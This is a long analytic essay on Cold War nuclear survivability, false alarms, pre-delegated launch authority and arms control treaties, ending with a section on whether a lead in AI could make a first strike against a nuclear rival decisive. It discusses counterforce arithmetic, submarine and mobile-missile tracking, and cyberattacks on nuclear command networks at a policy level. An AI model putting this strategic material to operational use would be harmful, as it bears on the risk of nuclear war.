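Surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left to order their launch. SAC moved into an underground command post in Nebraska in January 1957, with concrete walls two feet thick, but a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon would still have destroyed it. From 3 February 1961, SAC kept a general and a team of controllers in the air at all times, in an aircraft nicknamed "Looking Glass". It added three auxiliary airborne posts in April 1962 and continued the round-the-clock flights until 1990. An attacker could no longer be confident that destroying one headquarters would stop the bombers and missiles from being used. The drawback was that more people had to be able to pass on a launch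 order.

Dispersal created a similar problem of control. By 1960 American nuclear bombs hung under allied aircraft at European airfields, guarded by perhaps one young American sentry. The National Security Archive quotes officials' worries about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) had suggested locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command. Engineers named these permissive action links. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan to fit the locks. On 6 June 1962 he ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

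Early locks were simple switches or combination locks. Later ones sat deep inside the weapon and disabled it after too many wrong codes. Fitting them took until about 1976, partly because the armed forces feared that a code might not arrive in wartime. Locks helped weapons survive an attack only indirectly, by making it safer to spread them out and move them in a crisis.

### Buying minutes

Early warning gave the alert bombers time to take off. The first large missile-warning radar, in Greenland, began operating around the end of 1960, and the last of the three sites, in England, followed in 1963. Together they gave about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, consult the president and launch every alert bomber and some of the missiles. In the early 1970s, satellites that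 detected the heat of a launch extended the notice to 25 to 30 minutes. But some warnings were false. The Greenland radar reported an attack in October 1960 after picking up echoes from the Moon, and in 1969 a White House analyst found that half the initial reports from another type of radar were false.

Better warning made it possible to launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the first enemy warhead lands so that the attack hits empty silos. Harold Brown, the future defence secretary, argued in 1970 that this possibility would make an attack "relatively risky and unattractive". Launch on warning can therefore reduce the reward for striking first, but a government has only minutes to decide, from sensor data, whether to fire missiles that can't be recalled as bombers can. McNamara reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in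 office, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. Nitze, who worried more than almost anyone about the silos' vulnerability, said that launching on warning in an intense crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous".

The Pentagon nevertheless put its version, launch under attack, into the war plan on 1 October 1979. On 9 November, a program simulating a Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and screens there, at SAC and at the Pentagon showed a massive attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown told Carter that they had dismissed the warning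 in under six minutes and had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

Other accounts are less reassuring. Kimball (2019) says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and according to a later National Security Archive release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown was trying to show that the system had worked, so he may have understated the confusion. On either account, the confusion lasted about as long as the three to seven minutes that Carter's national security adviser thought a president would have to decide. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same error could have ended worse if it had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a period of greater tension.

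The 1979 option was also hard to use. In 1981, a Pentagon study examined a submarine missile attack on command posts, which would leave three and a half minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order. The study found no combination of equipment and procedures that was fast enough. In a directive that year, Reagan said the United States would not rely on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do.

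Pre-delegated authority also saved time, by allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking the president first. Eisenhower approved it in May 1957, and officials revised the detailed instructions until 1960. According to Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, commanders could use this authority only if an attack threatened American territory or major American forces and there was no time or no means to reach the president. The authority lapsed once contact was possible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required Strategic Air Command (SAC) to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. The rules for forces overseas were looser. If a conventional Soviet offensive had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, their commander could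 have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. This limited the risk of misuse but weakened the deterrent, because a Soviet leader who hoped to win by killing the president would not be put off by an arrangement he had never heard of. The Soviet Union later built a system with a similar purpose, Perimeter, which let a few officers in a deep bunker send launch orders if they lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions. It reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire on a warning, but it left the final decision to very few people.

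### Did survivable forces bring stability?

*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes the official account of the Cold War, in which forces that could survive an attack, under the firm control of two leaders, made nuclear war pointless. Some Soviet evidence supports the claim that the forces could survive. According to the National Security Archive, by about 1970 Soviet planners thought a preemptive strike had little chance of success because American forces were too dispersed to destroy in one blow. The false alarms and pre-delegated authority are evidence against the claim of firm control, which a force's ability to survive does not guarantee.

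Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that nuclear forces stay safe from a first strike. In *The End of MAD?* (2006) they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's shrunken arsenal and found it could probably destroy every long-range weapon. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) they argued that accurate warheads had undermined hardening and that better sensors were undermining concealment. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance by 2017.

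Critics of the 2006 model object that it assumes complete surprise, and that a president who relied on it would risk losing several cities if it were wrong. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded in 2016 that the United States probably could not destroy enough of China's growing force to make an attempt worthwhile, largely because mobile missiles are hard to find. These objections are persuasive evidence that a sane president would not attack, but Russian or Chinese planners may still fear a first strike and could respond to the model by putting their own missiles on higher alert.

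The case for stability depends most heavily on submarines. Wohlstetter and Rowen warned in 1959 that an enemy might track a moving launcher, or find it after its first shot. The US Navy later used seabed microphones to detect noisy Soviet submarines at great distances, and in 1969 the USS *Lapon* followed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green collect much of this evidence and argue that American intelligence against submarines and mobile missiles was much better than most scholars had assumed.

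A first strike would have to sink every submarine within the same few minutes, before any could fire, which is much harder than following one. The Soviet Union also adapted. From the 1970s it built missiles that could reach the United States from waters near its own coast, where its navy could protect the submarines, and it later made its submarines quieter. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union could track American missile submarines in the same way. The American force at sea was therefore survivable from its first patrols, while the Soviet Union had to keep working to make its own survivable.

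Green makes a broader objection in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). If secure forces were enough for deterrence, the superpowers should have stopped competing once both had them. Instead they spent the 1970s and 1980s buying more accurate missiles and hunting each other's submarines, because leaders thought the balance could still shift. Green is probably right that leaders never fully trusted the balance, but Podvig found that much of the Soviet build-up came from the arms industry's own momentum. Crisis stability also does not require arms race stability, because a leader who worries about losing a secure force in ten years has a reason to buy weapons now but much less reason to attack immediately.

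### How long the danger lasted

The time between a threat and its remedy varied widely. The dates below are when each entered service, and those for Soviet forces can only be approximate.

| What was vulnerable | Threat appears | Remedy in service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers, to Soviet bombers | 1955–56 | One-third on ground alert, 1960 | 4–5 years |
| American forces, to Soviet intercontinental missiles | About the start of 1960 | First Polaris patrol, November 1960; all 41 boats, 1967 | Under 1 year for the first boat, about 7 for the fleet |
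| SAC's headquarters, to the same missiles | About the start of 1960 | Continuous airborne command post, February 1961 | About 1 year |
| Soviet forces, to American bombers | About 1950 | Silos and missile submarines in large numbers, 1966–68 | 16–18 years |
| American weapons in Europe, to theft or misuse | Late 1950s | Locks on all of them, about 1976 | More than 15 years |

The United States was vulnerable only briefly, partly because the Navy had started work on Polaris before the Soviet missiles existed, and partly because the Soviet Union built few of them at first. The Soviet Union was vulnerable for much longer, but the danger may have eased well before its silos and submarines were ready. At a briefing in September 1963, Kennedy heard that even if the United States struck first, Soviet retaliation would kill at least 30 million Americans, and he concluded that preemption was "not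 possible for us".

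## What did agreements do to nuclear windows?

A government could protect its own forces on its own, but it needed its rival's consent to limit what the rival built. An agreement could narrow a window in four ways. It could reduce the reward for moving first, or slow the shift in power so that no single year's loss was worth a war. It could make the shift visible, which matters because a state may attack a programme it only suspects. It could also give leaders time to find out whether an attack was real. Most nuclear agreements worked mainly in one or two of these ways. SALT I, the first limit on long-range missiles, however, made one window wider.

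### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, Truman's negotiator at the United Nations, proposed to close the atomic window before any rival had a bomb. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb fuel. Nobody else could lawfully run such a plant, so an inspector who found one outside the authority's control would need no further proof of cheating. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working.

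Baruch also estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that a country that seized one of the authority's plants on its own soil could do it in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Even if the plan had worked, the other powers would therefore have had at most a year to respond, which is why Baruch insisted that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment.

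Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states first banning the bomb and only then discussing how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any sign of changing its position in the next six months. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further.

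In either order, one side had to act first and trust the other to follow. If the ban came first, the United States would have had to destroy its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and then hope that Moscow let inspectors in. If control came first, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own bomb project while American bombs still existed. Nothing could have forced Washington to destroy those bombs as promised, and American scientists would still have known how to build more. Baruch's plan would have taken effect in stages, which made each step smaller, but the Soviet Union would still have lost its secrecy before the United States gave up its bombs.

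A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved a call for permanent international inspection, but he seems to have done so to strengthen the Soviet position in the debate. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

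### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link in June 1963, about six months after the United States formally proposed one. The hotline gave leaders more time in a crisis by reducing this delay.

Schelling had already seen that such a link would not let either government verify what the other was doing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he discussed a scenario that Gromyko had described, in which Soviet radar operators mistake meteors for missiles and Soviet bombers take off. American bombers take off in response, and when the two fleets detect each other over the Arctic, each government concludes that the attack is real. The leaders would have a few hours at most to arrange for both fleets to turn back, and each would have to see the other's bombers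 turning. Schelling therefore wanted inspection arrangements that governments could expand in an emergency. For example, inspectors sent to monitor a ban on nuclear tests could have the training and radios to check on bomber bases too.

The hotline agreement included no inspections, so the hotline worked best when the other side could check a message by other means. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship off Egypt, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to the ship's aid. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet and could see roughly where the aircraft went.

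### Defences that favour the attacker

A missile defence can make a first strike more tempting even if it could never stop a full attack. Suppose one side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 900 of them. A defence able to stop 100 warheads would have been almost useless against the original 1,000, but it might stop all 100 that survive.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited each side to two defended sites and 200 interceptors. They halved both limits in 1974. Submarines alone could overwhelm a defence that small, so for thirty years the treaty reduced the reward for striking first.

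It also ruled out a defence of missile silos that might have helped. Nixon's planned system, Safeguard, would have used up to twelve sites to protect silos. Defending silos makes a first strike less rewarding, and the Minuteman missiles could have benefited from the protection later. But Soviet planners were right to doubt that such a system would stay limited to silos, because Nixon hoped it might eventually cover cities too.

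### What SALT I left out

The SALT I agreement, signed on the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, and each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. If one side fires all its missiles, it destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the other side still has 500. Now suppose each side has 200 missiles with ten warheads each. The attacker can destroy all 200 silos with only 40 missiles, which leaves it with 160 missiles and 1,600 warheads while the other side has none.

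| Warheads on each missile | Missiles used per silo destroyed | Warheads destroyed per warhead used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 |

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* measures instability by the ratio in the last column. If two sides have identical forces and one fires everything, the ratio is the share of the victim's force that the attack destroys. A ratio above 1 means the attacker can destroy the whole force and keep missiles in reserve. Extra warheads make a missile in a silo a more powerful weapon and a more valuable target, so both sides have more reason to fire early.

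The Soviet Union needed about 2,100 land-based warheads to aim two at every American silo. In 1972 it had only 1,600 launchers, with one warhead on each. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) puts the Soviet total at roughly 2,200 warheads in 1975 and 5,630 in 1980, on about 1,400 missiles. More than 3,000 of those warheads were on 308 very large SS-18 missiles, enough on their own to aim two at every American silo.

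SALT I allowed both sides to add warheads to their existing missiles, and probably encouraged it, because a government that can't add missiles has more reason to add warheads to the ones it has. The agreement slowed the shift in power that came from building more missiles, which satellites could count, but not the more dangerous shift that came from adding warheads and improving accuracy. Soviet missiles were less accurate than Americans believed, so at first the window grew much faster in American estimates than in reality.

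### The ban Nixon would not offer

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the omission to the summer of 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both sides to stop where they were, with no new launchers, no missile defences and no multi-warhead missiles. He warned that the arms race would move to any weapon the agreement left out. Nixon would not let him present the proposal. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, expected multi-warhead missiles to preserve an American lead, and in June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multi-warhead missiles two years later.

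The opportunity for a ban was short. Satellites can show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Satellites and radars can detect test flights, however, so each side could have monitored a test ban without inspections, provided that neither had already tested the weapon enough to trust it. The United States began testing in August 1968. It had flown seven multi-warhead Minuteman tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more in the following year. After those tests, the Soviet Union would have needed to inspect American missiles to know what they carried.

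Michael Krepon writes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that a panel of senior advisers told the Nixon administration that a ban on MIRV tests needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Kieninger finds that the White House demanded inspectors anyway because it expected Moscow to refuse. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully. Krepon doesn't accept this, since everyone involved knew that the number of warheads would rise and silos would become more vulnerable.

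Moscow might have refused a fair offer too, because a test ban would have left the Americans with a partly tested weapon and the Soviet Union with none. One person interviewed by the American public broadcaster WGBH recalled senior Soviet officials who believed their government would have accepted anyway, but Kissinger disagreed. His aide William Hyland called the refusal to seek a ban the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon could have got the Pentagon to accept both a ban and a strict limit on defences.

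Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, reasonably argued that putting extra warheads on each missile would leave the United States with more to retaliate with after a Soviet first strike. He was right about missiles in submarines, but extra warheads on missiles in silos gave the Soviet Union more to gain by attacking.

### When a lower ceiling is more dangerous

A treaty can also make a first strike easier by reducing the number of targets. Schelling supposed that a country can deter an attack only if 100 of its missiles would survive, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker has to fire about 200, one at each, to bring the survivors down to 100. If the country has 400, the attacker needs two shots at each, or 800 in all, and if it has 800, the attacker needs three at each, or 2,400.

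If a treaty held both sides to 200 missiles, each would already have just enough to disarm the other, and a few hidden missiles would give a cheat a comfortable margin. With a ceiling of 800, a cheat would have to build another 1,600 without anyone noticing, and neither side would need to panic over the other's small lead. Schelling warned that the example was too simplified to justify arms races in general. It assumes the attacker fires everything at once, and it doesn't apply to submarines the attacker cannot find.

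The argument also depends on each missile having one warhead. With ten on each, an attacker could deliver those 2,400 warheads with 240 missiles, well within a ceiling of 800. The defender could retaliate with 100 warheads from ten surviving missiles, but reducing 800 missiles to ten would take the attacker only about 500 missiles, which is still within the ceiling. SALT I set high ceilings, as Schelling's arithmetic recommends, but it also allowed multiple warheads on each missile, which made high ceilings unsafe.

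### Inspections and launch notices

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these missiles could reach their targets in about ten minutes, so removing them gave leaders more time to respond to an attack. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

The treaty also made weapons production more visible. The Soviet Union had assembled its banned SS-20 missiles at a factory in Votkinsk, and still made a permitted missile there with a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived outside the factory gates and could examine anything leaving that was large enough to be an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

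Schelling worried that inspection could expose the forces it was supposed to protect. Hurricane winds had once grounded a large part of the American bomber force, and he thought it much better for the Soviet Union not to know exactly when such things happened. Inspectors at a factory gate largely avoid this problem because they learn what a rival builds without learning where it hides the missiles.

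In May 1988 the two governments also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch area and the expected point of impact. Reagan had publicly proposed this in November 1982. Notice is a very easy way to give leaders time, because a radar operator who expects a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But it works only if it reaches the operator. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway, which was not a party to the 1988 agreement, had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews.

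### START II

George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin agreed to ban multi-warhead land-based missiles in START II, which they signed in January 1993. The physicist Art Hobson had compared several ways of basing land-based missiles and found that putting single-warhead missiles in existing silos would quickly improve stability. Mobile missiles could do so too, but only if scattered at random over large areas. If 500 warheads sat on trains or trucks at known garrisons, one to three submarines could destroy them with little warning.

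START II never entered into force. Russia ratified it in 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. The link made sense for Russia because having fewer land-based warheads would have weakened its retaliatory strike, making it easier for American defences to stop.

The United States moved to single warheads anyway, which shows that a state can make its silos less attractive targets without a treaty. It retired the last of its ten-warhead MX missiles in 2005, and the Pentagon announced in 2010 that every Minuteman would carry only one warhead. Russia did not follow, and in 2010 it still had about 1,100 warheads on 331 land-based missiles.

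### Did agreements only record what both sides wanted?

Sceptics argue that governments sign away only what they don't want, and SALT I gives them good evidence. Kissinger acknowledged in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the American totals exactly matched the force the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. American officials liked the bargain for much the same reason. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points, said of the Soviets that the United States was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". The notes also conceded that Congress would not have paid for the full Safeguard system, so the United States gave up little even by limiting its defences.

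But Krepon reports that Soviet factories were turning out 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the negotiations. At that rate the Soviet Union would have added at least 1,000 in the five years of the agreement, though nobody knows whether it would have continued. In a July 1970 memo quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2012), Kissinger told Nixon that a limited agreement would relieve the most immediate threat to the Minuteman silos and "gain some time to adjust our posture". The agreement did gain time, which the United States used to deploy more warheads.

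The INF Treaty is harder for sceptics to explain. Both sides destroyed missiles they had recently spent heavily to deploy, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending helped, but he could not have removed the American missiles from Europe by cutting his own budget.

The sceptical view is right that both governments already wanted to avoid war by mistake when they agreed to the hotline and launch notices. Those agreements could still help, because in Schelling's model two sides that want to avoid war can still attack each other if neither is sure the other won't attack first. Agreements were much weaker where one government hoped to win the competition, as Nixon did with multi-warhead missiles and Stalin did with the bomb.

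### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China. Six months after the treaty expired, the two sides were not in dialogue, and a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

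China has little reason to accept a ceiling on warheads. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A freeze at those levels would leave China with the small force that Schelling thought easiest to disarm. Trump says the Chinese have asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return for a halt.

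Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). One small sign of movement was that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

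A dialogue on risks might produce more hotlines and launch notices, which would give leaders time. It would not slow the growth of anyone's arsenal or restore the inspections. The quickest way to expand an arsenal is to put extra warheads on existing missiles. A Minuteman that now carries one warhead can carry up to three. If Washington and Moscow both do this, they will bring back the exchange ratio that START II was supposed to end.

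The table counts the years from the first formal proposal or the opening of talks to signature.

| Measure | Main channel | Years to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Slower and more visible shift | Never agreed | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Hotline, 1963 | Time | About 0.5 | In use in crises from 1967 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Lower reward for striking first | 2.5 | Lasted until 2002 |
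| SALT I, 1972 | Slower shift | 2.5 | Froze launchers while warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Visibility and time | 6 | Removed 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Time | 5.5 | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue |
| START II, 1993 | Lower reward for striking first | 1 | Never took force |
| New START, 2010 | Slower and more visible shift | 1 | Expired in February 2026 |

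## Could a lead in AI be decisive, and how long would it last?

Since the 1960s no government has been able to attack a major nuclear power without risking its own cities. A lead in AI would be decisive only if it removed that risk or made it irrelevant. Some writers think this could happen within a few years, or even months, of AI taking over AI research. Others think a state with well-hidden nuclear weapons would stay too dangerous to attack however far behind it fell in AI. Even if the leader could use AI to disarm such a state, it would need time to do so, and evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals catch up quickly.

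### The case for a decisive lead

People who expect a decisive lead think AI will first speed up AI research, which will widen the leader's advantage. The leader could then develop weapons, run cyber operations or expand its industry faster than anyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the outcome depends on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next had started. If the change took decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, and none would be likely to dominate.

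*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its supporters' writings. Supporters argue that while people do the research, a rival can keep up by hiring similar people. Once AI systems do most of it, the side with better systems also does better research, so even a small gap keeps widening. A shortage of chips or electricity might slow the leader down, but supporters expect AI to help with that too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate human-level systems from much more capable ones. He expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, since robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He suggested that once its victory was certain,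 the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI, but such an offer faces the commitment problem.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, describes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, but could not stop nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could stop the retaliation as well. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and benefited from a smallpox epidemic.

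### Why a nuclear rival is hard to dominate

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon replies that a state can be safe without being nearly as strong as its enemies. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon writes that great-power conflict before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, in which size and strength counted most. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

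To escape the auction, the leader would need a near-perfect first strike or defence. 80000_Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviews two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who point out that even a 95 per cent effective strike would leave Russia or China able to do enormous damage. Five per cent of current stockpiles is about 30 Chinese warheads or 250 Russian ones. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon, or launch hundreds of warheads based on its output, when nobody could test the system beforehand. Winter-Levy also cites American restraint when only the United States had atomic bombs, though officers doubted then that their few bombs could win a war.

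Fearon also objects that people who credit superintelligence with any power that physics allows can dismiss every countermeasure in advance. He therefore looks for things it could not do. He argues that it could not predict a general's plan of attack if the general chose among several by tossing a coin in private, or reliably forecast the result of a unique operation with thousands of steps. Nor could it end disagreements among the people who have to build and use a new weapon. Fearon concedes that he has no countermeasure to suggest if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders.

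### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies have to listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, the ocean distorts it, and growing ship traffic adds noise. Winter-Levy says submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones that patrol continuously. It might also help an attacker break into the systems a navy uses to track and communicate with its own boats.

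The other side would respond, perhaps by jamming the sensors or playing submarine recordings through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon passes on a more drastic suggestion to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where hostile navies can't reach them.

An attacker would need near-perfect tracking to destroy every submarine. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker needs a 99.9 per cent chance against each one. Missing even one would probably be a catastrophe, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

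### Mobile missiles

AI is better suited to finding missile launchers on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. He also points out that other governments might not notice a rival getting better at reading images it already had, though they would see it covering the seabed with sensors. A window could therefore open without the vulnerable side knowing.

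Many of the defences are cheap. Crews can hang netting over roads, move at night or under cloud, and drive faster. If a country has 100 launchers and builds 900 convincing dummies, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has to hit 1,000 moving vehicles. In a crisis, the defending country could also attack the satellites, although that might start the war it was trying to prevent. The analyst Edward Geist argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data well enough for a perfect strike. Fearon agrees that the strike is unlikely to work but puts more weight on the number of things that could go wrong.

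### Missile defence

Present missile defences are far too small to stop even the warheads that survived a first strike. The online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts 44 US interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all if each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. Thirty surviving Chinese warheads would therefore overwhelm US defences.

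The essay argues that AI could make it affordable to build thousands of ground-based interceptors and put about 100,000 more in orbit. But an attacker can add decoys, which cost less than interceptors, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also use other weapons. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. This would preserve deterrence, but it would be horrible, since a government would have to trust agents abroad to guard the bombs.

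### Command networks

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. An attacker might only need to delay the defender's order to fire until it had destroyed the remaining launchers and submarines, without permanently disabling the command network.

Such an attack would be very hard to rehearse, because the victim might discover the intrusion and think a real strike had begun. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without their leaders. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, and each British prime minister leaves sealed instructions aboard the missile submarines. Fearon recommends separating nuclear networks from the internet much more strictly and issuing random codes on paper, which nobody can steal by hacking. He expects any damage from a cyberattack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow it with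 bombs or overthrow the government.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

Much of this reassurance assumes that the defender has dispersed its forces. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that a surprise attacker would therefore have to find only a handful of submarines at sea, since most other targets, including the silos, would be in known places. According to the essay, a secret American study found in 1983 that the MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, though only on generous assumptions. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a reply. Interceptors would stop any surviving missiles. The essay estimates that building all this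 would take two to five years once one country has a large enough lead in AI.

A worried government could correct much of the peacetime weakness by keeping some launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, and it could do so long before a rival had put 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The rival might disguise the interceptors as something harmless, such as data centres in space, but it would have to keep the secret through years of launches. The bigger danger may be that the government responds by putting its forces on higher alert, which would make accidents and false alarms more dangerous.

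Some of the essay's assumptions about AI are already out of date. In its timeline, models complete software tasks of about an hour in 2026 and tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Each task would take a human expert at least eight hours. The AI in the scenario may therefore arrive years early, but the satellites and interceptors would still have to be built and launched.

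### Gains short of nuclear war

An AI leader could still gain a great deal without disarming anyone. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and even nuclear powers have interests they would not risk nuclear war to protect. Fearon compares the likely military gains to those from drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks AI could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an invasion. A side that could secure its own networks while shutting down its enemy's might also win conventional battles easily for a while. He expects defenders to benefit more once both sides have similar AI, because attacking troops must cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

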